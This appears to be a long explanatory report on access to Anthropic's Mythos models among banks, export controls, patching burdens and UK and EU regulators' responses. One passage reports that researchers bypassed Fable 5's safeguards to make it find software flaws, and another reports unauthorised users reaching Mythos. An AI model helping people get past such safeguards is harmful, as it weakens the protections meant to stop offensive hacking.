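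Moynihan expects the cost to fall. "Once you patch, you don't have to patch as much," he said. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, disagreed, because software keeps changing and people keep finding new ways to attack it. A bank may also have to patch a program again soon after it has finished, according to Cembalest's paper, because language models don't give the same answer every time and different users may find different flaws in the same code.

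Moynihan is probably right about the backlog of old flaws, which should shrink as staff work through it. But developers keep releasing more capable models. By July, JPMorgan's security team had tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and Opet judged it nearly as capable at attacking software as some leading American models.

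## The dispute over which banks could use the model

The banks repairing flaws in May were nearly all large and American. Around 22 April, iAfrica reported that Anthropic had not given any bank in Australia, Britain or the rest of Europe access to Mythos Preview. Small American banks had no direct access either. On 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks "of all sizes" had expressed concern about this (Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

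Some of the banks left out asked whether JPMorgan had received an advantage, and a source told Reuters in April that somebody would probably raise the matter with the US Treasury. JPMorgan declined to comment. It was the obvious target because it was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named, but the same story, published on CNA, said Bank of America had also been in the programme from the start. Several other large American banks had the model by 20 April, so any advantage was not limited to JPMorgan.

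### What a head start is worth

Early access to Mythos gives a bank a chance to fix flaws in its systems before an attacker with a similar model finds them. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. On that forecast, a bank that began searching in April had at least eight months to make repairs, while one that had to wait until December might have none. Pat Opet's judgement of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July suggests that banks may have had even less time than Anthropic predicted.

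European officials made a similar argument. According to Banking Exchange, the European Commission wanted European banks to be able to test their defences with the model, because it feared they would be exposed if American firms saw the flaws first. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reports that Joachim Nagel, head of Germany's central bank, called on 21 April for every institution to have access, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse.

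Early access to the model helps a bank most in finding flaws in its own code. When Microsoft finds and patches a flaw in its own product, every bank that uses the product can install the patch, with or without access to the model. But nobody outside a bank is likely to search the programs it wrote for itself, and the dangerous combinations of minor flaws depend on how each bank has connected its systems.

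### The case for keeping the group small

Each new organisation with access adds staff who could misuse the model and accounts that attackers could steal. The British government wrote to Anthropic's leaders on 15 April that its AI Security Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any other model it had tested. Deutsche Bank's Christian Sewing supported the limits even though his bank stood to gain from wider access.

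On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos. Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating, and there was no sign of malicious intent at that point, according to iAfrica. The trade site FStech commented in *European banks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos ‘soon’* that the model might not be as secure as advertised.

The reported unauthorised use happened two weeks after the launch, when the programme was still small, so it is a fair argument for adding members slowly. It also slightly weakens the case for exclusion because, if the report was right, people without permission were using the model while European banks with a legitimate need for it were still waiting.

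### Promises to banks abroad

Anthropic had itself raised expectations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026), published on 16 April, quoted Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, as saying that British financial institutions would get the model "in the next week". Computer Weekly's *Bank cyber teams on red alert as Anthropic promises them Mythos* described this as the banks' chance to close the security holes the model had exposed. Five days later, Reuters' sources said banks in Europe might have to wait days or weeks while Anthropic checked that it could extend access securely.

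On 19 May European banks still had no access to the model. Payment Expert (2026) reported that the US government had stepped in after weeks of talks because it feared that the model's strong hacking abilities could spread too widely overseas or fall into the wrong hands. The article's chronology is questionable, since it says JPMorgan was given access after that intervention, although Anthropic had named the bank at the launch. The delay itself is not in doubt, as Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said at the end of May that British banks had not yet worked out access.

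According to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*, Japan's three largest banks, MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corp. and Mizuho Bank, asked for access to the model when they met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, during his visit to Japan on 12 May. The American side indicated that it would look favourably on the request. The next day, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) cited a source who put the wait at about two weeks. The meeting suggests that the US government already had a large say in who got the model a month before it issued any formal order.

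### The price, and what large banks passed on

Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7, the company's best widely available model at the time. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Mike Krieger of Anthropic told Reuters that prices should be low enough to encourage use and high enough to be "funding the business".

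For a hypothetical bank with ten million lines of code, at ten tokens a line, feeding all of it to the model once would cost $2,500, which almost any bank could afford. But a serious search requires the model to reread the code many times and write long chains of reasoning and test programs. If the model went through the code 100 times and wrote half as much as it read, the bank would pay $250,000 for input and $625,000 for output. JPMorgan could easily afford the $875,000 total, but a small local bank might have to choose between the search and hiring several security staff.

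Anthropic had promised $100 million in credits. Divided equally among the first 50 or so partners, that would be about $2 million each, enough to pay for the hypothetical search twice. The credits did not help banks that Anthropic had not admitted.

One of Reuters' sources added that smaller banks lacked the processing power to use the model, according to a May story carried by ARY News. This is a little puzzling, because a model that customers pay for by the token normally runs on somebody else's computers. The source may have meant the computers a bank needs to run copies of its systems, so that the model can test attacks safely.

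Several sources told Reuters that the large banks were sharing data on their findings so that banks without the model could prepare. The sources didn't say how many small banks received this information or how detailed it was. It would be most useful for software that large and small banks buy from the same supplier, and of little use for programs that only the small bank has. Sharing also increases the risk of a leak, because the details of an unpatched flaw could get out through any bank that receives them.

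Small banks could also use Claude Security, which doesn't require access to Mythos. Many of them buy nearly all their software, so they may gain more from a supplier having access to Mythos than from having it themselves.

### The expansion of 2 June

Anthropic's first large expansion, which favoured suppliers, added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic said many of them maintained software that other organisations rely on, and estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The newly represented industries it mentioned were power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

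Finance got a share too. Figueiredo and Gerace (2026), in *More financial services firms to get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported on 3 June that further financial firms would be admitted, at a time when British and other authorities were growing more worried. The ones whose names became public mostly serve banks and investors from behind the scenes:

- Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades, confirmed that it would get access.
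- SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions, would also get it, according to the Belgian newspaper De Tijd, which Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026) cites (the Dutch title says Euroclear is getting access to the model).
- Broadridge, an American technology supplier to much of the financial industry, joined in June, according to Kutler and Weldon.

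This order is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with a limited number of places, because a repair at SWIFT or Euroclear helps thousands of institutions. But it leaves the banks' own code unsearched. Anthropic accepted that the programme was far too small, and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

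### The export order of 12 June

A week later Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it was for organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic later said only a small number of trusted Glasswing partners had received it. Neither account names a bank among the recipients.

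Three days after the release, on the evening of Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched off both models for everyone.

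The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order did not affect any of the company's other models, which included Mythos Preview, the model the banks had been testing since April. Access still varied in practice. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos told Bloomberg that they still had Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, published on 19 June. But ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, learned that it would not get the access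 Anthropic had offered, and nobody outside Anthropic knew how the company was deciding individual cases.

| Model | Users before 12 June | After the order | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing members, including several large American banks | At least some American members kept it | Outside the order, according to Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 | A small number of trusted Glasswing partners | Anthropic switched it off for everyone | Selected American organisations, after approval on 26 June; the rollout abroad had begun by mid-July |
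| Fable 5 | The general public | Anthropic switched it off for everyone | Everyone, from 1 July |

American banks that kept Mythos Preview lost little, because Mythos 5 had existed for only three days. The order hurt banks abroad more, since their place in the queue now depended openly on the US government. British ministers hoped for an exemption, but White House officials indicated there was "zero chance" of one (Koopman, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, 2026).

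The return of the models on 1 July didn't solve the foreign banks' problem either. They could use Fable 5, but its filters redirect requests to find security flaws, even possibly defensive ones, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which doesn't have those filters, went first to American organisations. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported that partial return on 27 June, and Anthropic said three days later that it was still working with the government on access for its other domestic and foreign partners.

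### Access since July

A July paper from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, gives an outdated account of access to the models. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes Glasswing as "effectively halted" and says Anthropic has revoked access to its latest models. That was the situation in the second half of June, but by July the controls were gone and some American organisations had Mythos 5 back. Even in June, "halted" was too strong, since Cisco and Dragos were still using Mythos Preview. The ESRB's warning that European institutions cannot count on early access to such models is better founded.

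British banks' experience supports this. In early July, twelve weeks after White's promise, the chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks said that big British lenders still had no date for getting Mythos. In *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, Seers reports that Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and an adviser to the British government on AI in finance, said only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the British operations of American lenders. Access could therefore depend on where a bank's parent company was based, even among banks with the same regulator.

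Anthropic told Reuters on 14 July that it had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States, without saying which. ENISA did not get access until September, more than three months after Anthropic first offered it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agency got Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1, and that foreign institutions' access had remained uncertain after the June restrictions eased. A source told Bloomberg that Britain's own AI testing institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, didn't get 5.1 either.

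In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into its Cyber Verification Program, which may eventually allow more banks to use the model. Anthropic had said in June that it meant to use the programme to give many more organisations Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks. A bank might then get permission to search its own code without gaining access to the model's other abilities, which would address part of the concern about misuse.

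## British authorities: from the May statement to the November guidance

British regulators spent much of 2026 advising banks about Mythos Preview, a model that few British banks could use. The Bank of England oversees the financial system as a whole, and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), oversees individual banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

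### April: a warning and a reassurance

At the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Washington in mid-April, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called Mythos "a very serious challenge for all of us", according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, and wanted it to assess the threat quickly. He was less sure when to write rules. He said that rules introduced too early could miss their target or distort the technology's development, but that if they came too late "things can get out of control".

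On 22 April the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank co-chairs with the trade body UK Finance, met to discuss Mythos. It then announced that the industry was "prepared" for frontier AI, as Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported. The Bank had therefore backed both a warning and a reassurance within about a week.

Bailey's and CMORG's statements don't flatly contradict each other. Bailey was talking about the size of the threat and CMORG about the industry's readiness, and a bank can be ready for a serious threat. But it is unclear why CMORG was confident, since Anthropic had not yet given the model to any British bank. CMORG probably meant that banks had made and rehearsed plans for cyberattacks, which is little evidence that they could fix a large number of new flaws in time.

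In May CMORG brought firms together with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute to discuss the new models, and ran a webinar on reducing the risks. In June it issued guidance for firms, which the NCSC helped to develop.

### The joint statement of 15 May

In their joint statement, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury said that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They didn't name a model, but Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) connected the statement with Bailey's remarks about Mythos.

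The authorities' May statement included no evidence for the comparison. The Bank supplied some in July, from the AI Security Institute's tests. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a piece of software functioned, a task that takes a human expert about 12 hours. But the simulated attacks that Mythos Preview completed were on small company networks that nobody was defending, and the Bank accepted that the results did not show that models could reliably attack a well-defended target. This evidence supports the May claim well for finding and exploiting flaws in tests, but less well for breaking into a large bank.

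The authorities addressed much of the statement to boards. They said directors should understand the risk well enough to set a direction and should spend accordingly, particularly on systems that their makers no longer support. They said directors should also consider whether the firm has suitable insurance.

The authorities wanted firms to be able to assess and fix flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", with automation where it made sense, while controlling the risk that the fixes would cause problems. Tal Kollender and Sumeet Chabria disagreed over the same conflict when they discussed how fast to patch. The authorities did not set a number of days for patching or explain how a bank should balance speed against testing.

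Firms should also know which outside programs, services and open-source libraries they use, and be ready to fix large numbers of flaws that others find in them. They should restrict access to systems and data, secure their networks and consider automated defences that can keep up with an AI-driven attack. On recovery, the authorities mostly referred firms to advice the regulators had published in October 2025.

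In a footnote, the FCA and its partners said that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) warned clients not to dismiss it for that reason, because supervisors would now judge firms' existing controls against a more dangerous environment. A bank that took three weeks to install an urgent patch might have satisfied its supervisor in 2025 but not in 2026, even under the same rules. Baker McKenzie also advised clients to record why they had or had not adopted AI defences.

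Anthropic published its count of flaws a week later, so the statement can't have been a response to it.

### July: patching as a risk in itself

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 7 July cited Anthropic's figures for open-source software. It added that Palo Alto Networks had listed 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in its May update, compared with fewer than five in a usual month, and that Mozilla had fixed 423 Firefox bugs in a month, about 20 times its normal rate.

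The Bank argued from these examples that the patching itself could threaten the financial system, even if AI did not yet help anyone attack a well-defended bank. When many banks and suppliers quickly install far more patches, mistakes and outages become more likely and can spread through the systems that connect these firms.

Installing more patches can quickly increase the number of outages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one patch in 500 causes an outage and a bank installs 100 patches a month. It can expect one outage every five months. If it has to install 500 patches a month, it can expect one outage a month. If it also cuts testing so much that the failure rate doubles, it can expect two a month, ten times the original rate, even without an attack.

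Bailey also said in *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* (2026) that faster patching would increase the risk of disruption. He said it was vital for firms to act on the "guidance" released in May, though the footnote suggests that "guidance" is too strong a word.

The Bank thought the outcome would depend on how much better the models got at attacking, how soon criminals and hostile states got them, and how quickly firms sped up their repairs. It sketched three scenarios:

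- In the best case, defenders keep ahead and the backlog of unrepaired flaws stays roughly stable. Banks still have to patch constantly, and may come to depend on a handful of AI companies for their defence.
- In the middle case, large banks cope but some of their suppliers don't. An attack on a shared supplier, or a supplier's decision to shut down as a precaution, disrupts several banks at once.
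- In the worst case, attackers get much better models quickly and the backlog rises sharply. Banks rush out untested patches, suppliers can't help all their customers at the same time, and the disruption reaches payments and trading.

The Bank of England did not say how likely each of the three was. In all of them, banks have to patch much faster than before, and the Bank told firms to plan for this to last. Brian Moynihan of Bank of America expects the work to shrink once his bank has fixed its old flaws. If the Bank of England is right, Bank of America may need its thousand contractors for longer than he expects.

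The Bank was also concerned about smaller firms. They tend to have simpler systems and to buy more of their software, but they have fewer specialists and less money to install their suppliers' fixes quickly. The Bank saw a case for shared tools so that each small firm would not have to build its own defences.

Two days later, Bailey (2026) answered questions from Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee. His letter was somewhat more reassuring. He wrote that organisations seemed so far to have used the most powerful models mainly to find and fix flaws, and that the cost of running them could hold back poorer attackers. Although British banks were among those waiting for access, he defended some restrictions on it and said many firms were already using the latest models they could get.

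Bailey told Hillier that he could not disclose what supervisors knew about individual firms' preparations. When a Daily Mail writer called the Bank's own cyber defences unsophisticated, Bailey replied in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026) that this was "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous", but gave no details, for security reasons. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the industry is as prepared as CMORG said.

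### What firms told the regulators

On 2 September, the FCA published what firms had told it about using frontier models. The firms said AI was finding flaws faster than they could respond. Even after specialists had rejected a large share of the findings, enough real flaws remained to strain the people who repair and test systems. Several firms said they now paid less attention to how severe each flaw was and more to the damage a whole attack route could do, because the models could combine minor flaws.

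This supports what unnamed sources told Reuters about American banks in May, and it comes from a regulator. But the FCA did not name the firms or their models, or say how many flaws they had found. It also repeated that it was introducing no new expectations.

The Bank of England and the FCA also surveyed firms. In the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk profile over the next two years. Asked which area of cyber resilience had gained the most management attention because of frontier AI, 64% chose the handling of flaws and patches. The survey covered 196 British firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), an article published on 19 November.

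The 88% includes both firms that expect a moderate effect and firms that expect a high one. A bank that expects to hire a few more engineers could be in the same group as one that fears a long outage.

The July report includes figures from a different survey, which the Bank carried out before Anthropic announced Mythos. The Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026) reports that 57 firms responded between 19 January and 16 February. Of these, 82% put cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the financial system, and 26% put it first.

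### The draft guidance of 19 November

The Bank, the PRA and the FCA published draft guidance on cyber risk on 19 November, after a recent jump in reported incidents. It would apply to banks, building societies, insurers, the largest investment firms, the companies that run payment and settlement systems, and other firms subject to the FCA's operational resilience rules. It would also apply to some cryptoasset firms from October 2027. British branches of overseas firms are outside its scope, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) notes that regulators may still refer to it when they assess how a branch applies its parent's cyber policies.

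In May the authorities asked firms to repair flaws faster. The November draft makes the board responsible for knowing whether they do. According to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), directors would receive reports on the backlog of unpatched flaws and work with senior managers to set limits on how much risk from such flaws the firm will accept. A board might decide, for example, that no critical flaw in the payment system may stay open for more than seven days, and ask for an explanation whenever one does. This is close to what Abrol proposed in April. But because the guidance sets out principles and outcomes, each board would have to choose its own limit, and these limits could vary widely depending on how cautious the board is.

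The regulators also expect a firm to settle who can make decisions during an attack, even when information is incomplete, and to assess the risks of drastic steps such as taking core systems offline. A firm remains accountable when it relies on a supplier, and should test whether it could recover if that supplier were unavailable. A&O Shearman recalls that the PRA penalised this kind of reliance in a case where a senior manager had accepted a supplier's confirmations that were partly statements of intent. The PRA found that the manager had not taken reasonable steps.

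The most demanding request, reported by The Paypers, is that firms be able to rebuild their most important systems from nothing, without using backups they can no longer trust. An attacker who has been inside a bank for a month may have tampered with every backup made in that time, so restoring one could let the attacker back in. The bank would instead install clean copies of its software on empty machines. It would still need a trustworthy record of what each customer owns, which it can't get from a supplier, so in practice it has to keep some copies of its data where an attacker on its main network can't reach them.

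The Bank had raised this idea in July, calling it a "bare metal rebuild", and was still considering whether to expect it for the most important systems. It had also suggested a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum level of service while the main system was down.

Like the May statement, the draft creates no new rules. "Our response shouldn't always be more rules," said Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, in LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*. But once final, it would have a stronger status than the May statement, as a formal supervisory statement from the Bank and the PRA and formal guidance from the FCA. The regulators intend to use it when they supervise firms and enforce existing rules. Katharine Braddick, the PRA's chief executive, said the day before publication that her organisation would give cyber and operational resilience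 much more weight in its supervision. Firms have until 26 February 2027 to comment.

AI is less prominent in the November guidance than in the May statement. The regulators wrote the draft to apply to any technology and put their advice on AI in a separate paper, which they can update as the models change. That paper sets no expectations and is outside the formal consultation. Separating the two is probably the right way to keep the guidance from going out of date, but it leaves the advice most specific to models like Mythos with the least force.

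The Bank had announced in July that a consultation on cyber risk was coming, and the regulators gave other reasons for it, including firms' requests for clarity, so the guidance should not be attributed to Anthropic's May report. Anthropic's figures had a more visible effect on the July report, where they support the argument about the burden of patching.

On 26 November, the Bank said in its next *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that cyber and operational risks had "risen significantly", and pointed to more sophisticated AI agents and better models that anyone can download. The Bank will include frontier AI threats in its 2027 test of how firms withstand disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), and is preparing an exercise in which the authorities practise responding to several cyber incidents at once.

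## The European Systemic Risk Board's analysis of the patching gap

On 7 July, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published a warning and a report on the danger that hurried patching poses to the EU's financial system. The Bank of England described hurried patching as a danger to the financial system the same day. The ESRB's two documents are the fullest official account of why the patching gap matters to finance. The ESRB brings together the European Central Bank, national central banks and supervisors, the European Commission and independent experts. It does not supervise individual banks, and its warning creates no new duties for them.

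The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) dates from 25 June. According to the ESRB's accompanying press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the General Board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The press release gives no criteria for either rating.

The launch of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's May figures and the American export order all came between those two assessments, and the ESRB doesn't say how much weight it gave each. The ESRB's report uses data up to 1 June, so its staff could have drawn on Anthropic's figures, but neither document quotes them. The Board wrote about a class of models and gave Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples.

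### How the gap opens

Banks developed their patching routines when finding a critical flaw took skilled people a lot of work, so serious flaws arrived slowly enough for a bank to assess each one and deal with the worst first. In its warning, the ESRB describes patching in finance as mostly reactive, with banks installing periodic updates and responding to other flaws as they hear of them. This works as long as the number of flaws stays manageable.

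AI models increase the number of flaws found, and a bank has to assess each one separately. Staff have to work out which systems the flaw affects, how urgent it is and what the repair might break. If many critical flaws arrive at once, the assessment itself becomes a bottleneck, and less urgent flaws wait longer.

Banks also have less time to install a patch once it is released. In its warning, the ESRB estimates that writing an exploit and adapting it to a particular bank takes human experts days or weeks, but takes the new models minutes or hours. Attackers may therefore have a working exploit before every customer has installed the patch. The ESRB calls this a "collapse of defensive time buffers".

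This sequence ends in what the ESRB's report calls an "unpatchable" time window, in which a bank cannot test and install a fix before attackers can use it against the bank. The word is a little too strong, because the bank can still patch, though it may be too late to prevent an attack. In the meantime, it can disconnect the affected machine or watch it more closely.

A bank is more exposed when an attacker finds a flaw before the software's maker does, because there is no patch to install. The ESRB points out that the bank also would not know what signs of a break-in to look for.

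### The gap in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a bank takes ten days to test and install a patch. If attackers need three weeks to turn the patch into an exploit, the bank finishes with 11 days to spare. If they need one day, the bank is exposed for nine days, even though it works as fast as before. Halving its patching time to five days would cut the exposure to four days. The bank would have to finish within a day to avoid exposure entirely, and that is hard to imagine for a payment system.

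Now suppose that 200 flaws a week reach the same bank and its staff repair 120. The backlog grows by 80 a week and reaches 800 after ten weeks. Assessing 200 flaws at two hours each takes 400 hours, a full week's work for ten people, not counting the time for repairs.

Sorting flaws by urgency helps most when staff can fix all the critical ones. If 40 of the 200 weekly flaws are critical, staff who can make 120 repairs a week can fix all 40 and 80 of the others, so only lesser flaws pile up. But if 130 are critical, ten critical flaws a week go unrepaired even if staff fix nothing else. The ESRB is concerned that banks built their methods for the first situation and may end up in the second.

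Quicker testing shortens the exposure from each patch, but it reduces the backlog only if it also frees staff to make more repairs. Raising repairs from 120 to 200 a week would only stop the backlog from growing. At 240 a week, the bank would need 20 weeks to clear the 800 flaws in the backlog.

Suppliers may take longer than ten days to patch. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. Banks depend on companies like these. If attackers can exploit a flaw one day after its patch is released, and a supplier takes 91 days to install that patch, the supplier's customers may be exposed through it for 90 days, however quickly they patch their own machines.

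### Four choices, each with a cost

The ESRB expects overloaded banks to have to weigh four courses of action.

| What the bank does | What it risks |
|---|---|
| Installs patches quickly | Unstable systems |
| Takes time to assess and test | Attacks on flaws it already knows about |
| Repairs the most dangerous flaws first | Lesser flaws stay open for a long time, and attackers may combine them |
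| Changes to a different approach | Severe flaws are not repaired fast enough |

The ESRB does not say what the different approach might be. One possibility is to rank whole attack routes instead of single flaws, which several British firms later told the FCA they had begun to do.

The choice between speed and testing is the hardest, but a bank can make it differently for different systems. In another invented example, cutting the tests on a patch from ten days to three raises the chance that the patch causes an outage from 2% to 10%. An outage would cost €10 million, so the shorter tests add €800,000 to the patch's expected cost. A break-in would cost €100 million.

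On a system that faces the internet, each unpatched day might carry a 0.5% chance of a break-in. Patching seven days sooner is then worth about €3.5 million, so the bank should hurry. On an internal system with a daily chance of 0.05%, the same seven days are worth only €350,000, and the bank should finish its tests first. If better AI models raise that chance to 0.2%, the seven days become worth €1.4 million and the bank should hurry there too. Stronger attackers therefore justify faster patching, and the extra outages it causes, even for a bank that weighs the risks perfectly. In practice, no bank knows these percentages precisely.

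The ESRB also notes that regulation requires banks to follow set procedures for testing, validating and approving changes. These procedures keep systems stable but can slow down defence. The ESRB does not propose relaxing them.

A similar choice comes up once an attacker is inside. An automatic response can cut the intruder off within seconds, but it may also shut down a service that customers need. Waiting for a person to decide gives the intruder more time.

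### The comparison with CrowdStrike

As an example of the damage a bad update can do, the ESRB points to July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world without any attacker being involved. The ESRB describes it as the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

The comparison strongly supports the claim that a defensive measure can cause a worldwide outage when many organisations use the same product, but it fits ordinary patching less well. CrowdStrike sent its update straight to customers' machines, so most customers had no chance to test it. Banks usually test patches and install them on their own schedules, so a bad patch would hit some banks before others, and the early failures would warn the rest. This protection weakens as banks automate their patching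 and cut their tests, as nearly everyone is now advising them to do. The $5 billion figure also covers companies in every industry, so it is a poor guide to what a similar failure would cost banks.

### How one flaw becomes many failures

Most cyber incidents in finance have so far affected one institution at a time. The system copes because attacks rarely succeed and seldom overlap. The ESRB thinks cheaper, automated attacks could succeed and overlap more often, and shared software makes overlap much more likely.

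Banks often run the same or similar technology, so a flaw in a widely used product is present in many of them at once. An attacker who has built an exploit for one bank can reuse much of the work on the next. The same is true of a flaw at an outside supplier or in an open-source library, where the damage depends on how many institutions use that supplier or library.

In a hypothetical case, 20 banks each have a 1% chance of an outage on any given day. If their systems are separate, the chance that five or more fail on the same day is about one in 730,000. If all 20 instead depend on a single supplier with the same 1% chance of failing, they all go down together on one day in 100, on average. Each bank is equally reliable in both cases, and the average number of outages is the same, but when the shared supplier fails, customers cannot turn to another bank.

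The ESRB calls the risk "systematic" when attackers hit many institutions independently, and "systemic" when the attacks together impair the financial system. Systematic risk is most likely to become systemic through the companies that run payment, clearing and settlement systems, because banks cannot easily replace them. Repeated outages, even short ones, may also spread the damage if frightened customers move their money to banks or countries that look safer.

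Authorities can't fully see where the shared dependencies are. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risk, requires most of them to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB warns that these registers may omit the suppliers' own suppliers and the open-source components inside products, and that some institutions don't have to keep one. A register could omit wolfSSL, the library in which Mythos Preview found a flaw, because a bank might have it only inside another company's device.

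The ESRB does not think banks can solve the problem individually, because a bank can't rewrite its supplier's product or do a volunteer maintainer's work. It wants AI companies, software makers, security firms, maintainers, banks and authorities to coordinate their response, and suggests that the industry extend its existing joint projects to cover AI. This would help small institutions most, because licences, specialist staff and dealings with regulators cost them nearly as much as they cost a large bank.

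Other EU authorities share this concern. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports that the three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets warned of wider economic damage if disruption lasted several days or hit several institutions at once. They cited the ESRB, so their agreement is not separate evidence. The European Banking Authority (EBA) also warned in its autumn risk report that trouble at a shared technology provider could spread across several banks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026).

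### Three imagined crises

The ESRB's report ends with three hypothetical scenarios, in order of severity.

- Criminals get hold of capable models and attack smaller banks, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies. Most banks suffer only minor losses, though authorities have to wind up or rescue one, and some crypto companies go bankrupt. Customers of small banks move their deposits to large ones, rating agencies downgrade the small banks, and borrowing becomes more expensive for them.
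- Foreign intelligence services use the best models to spy on large EU banks and financial authorities. Within three months they have hidden access to most of them. The banks notice oddities and mostly put them down to noise in their systems. Payments continue as normal, but European banks gradually lose business to foreign rivals who know their plans.
- A hostile state obtains a powerful model, and European intelligence wrongly expects it to attack military and energy targets. It attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems instead, spreads false information to frighten the public, and leaks the model so that criminals and activists join in. Key services fail across the EU, with severe and lasting damage.

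The spying scenario is a useful addition because a bank that judged its security by the number of outages would miss the spying. Oddly, none of the three scenarios involves a patch. Nobody attacks a bank that is still testing a fix, and no hurried update brings down a payment system. The ESRB spends much of its report explaining how the patching gap could cause trouble, but in its scenarios capable attackers just find a way in. The Bank of England's worst case, in which banks rush out untested patches while suppliers struggle to help everyone, better illustrates the ESRB's argument.

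In all three scenarios, European institutions or authorities also lack proper access to comparable models. That assumption was fair in June, when the export controls were in force, but it is weaker now. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, and the EBA found that banks were already using frontier models to look for weaknesses in their systems. Access to the newest models is still uncertain, so the assumption could become true again.

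### How well the argument stands up

The loss of time has the most direct support of any step in the ESRB's argument. Himanshu Anand's half-hour exploit is consistent with it, although that was one researcher and one piece of software. Anthropic's May figures support the claim that models find more flaws, and the firms that spoke to the FCA said they could not keep up. European banks may also struggle to cope, since *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports deficiencies at 92% of lenders.

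The ESRB has much less evidence for the step from exposed banks to a damaged financial system. A bank that is exposed for nine days is harmed only if an attacker chooses it, can reach the affected system and gets past its other defences. The ESRB has no figures for how often this happens. It accepts that data on real-world use of the models are limited, but finds the available evidence "broadly consistent and corroborative". The benchmark it relies on is a simulated attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

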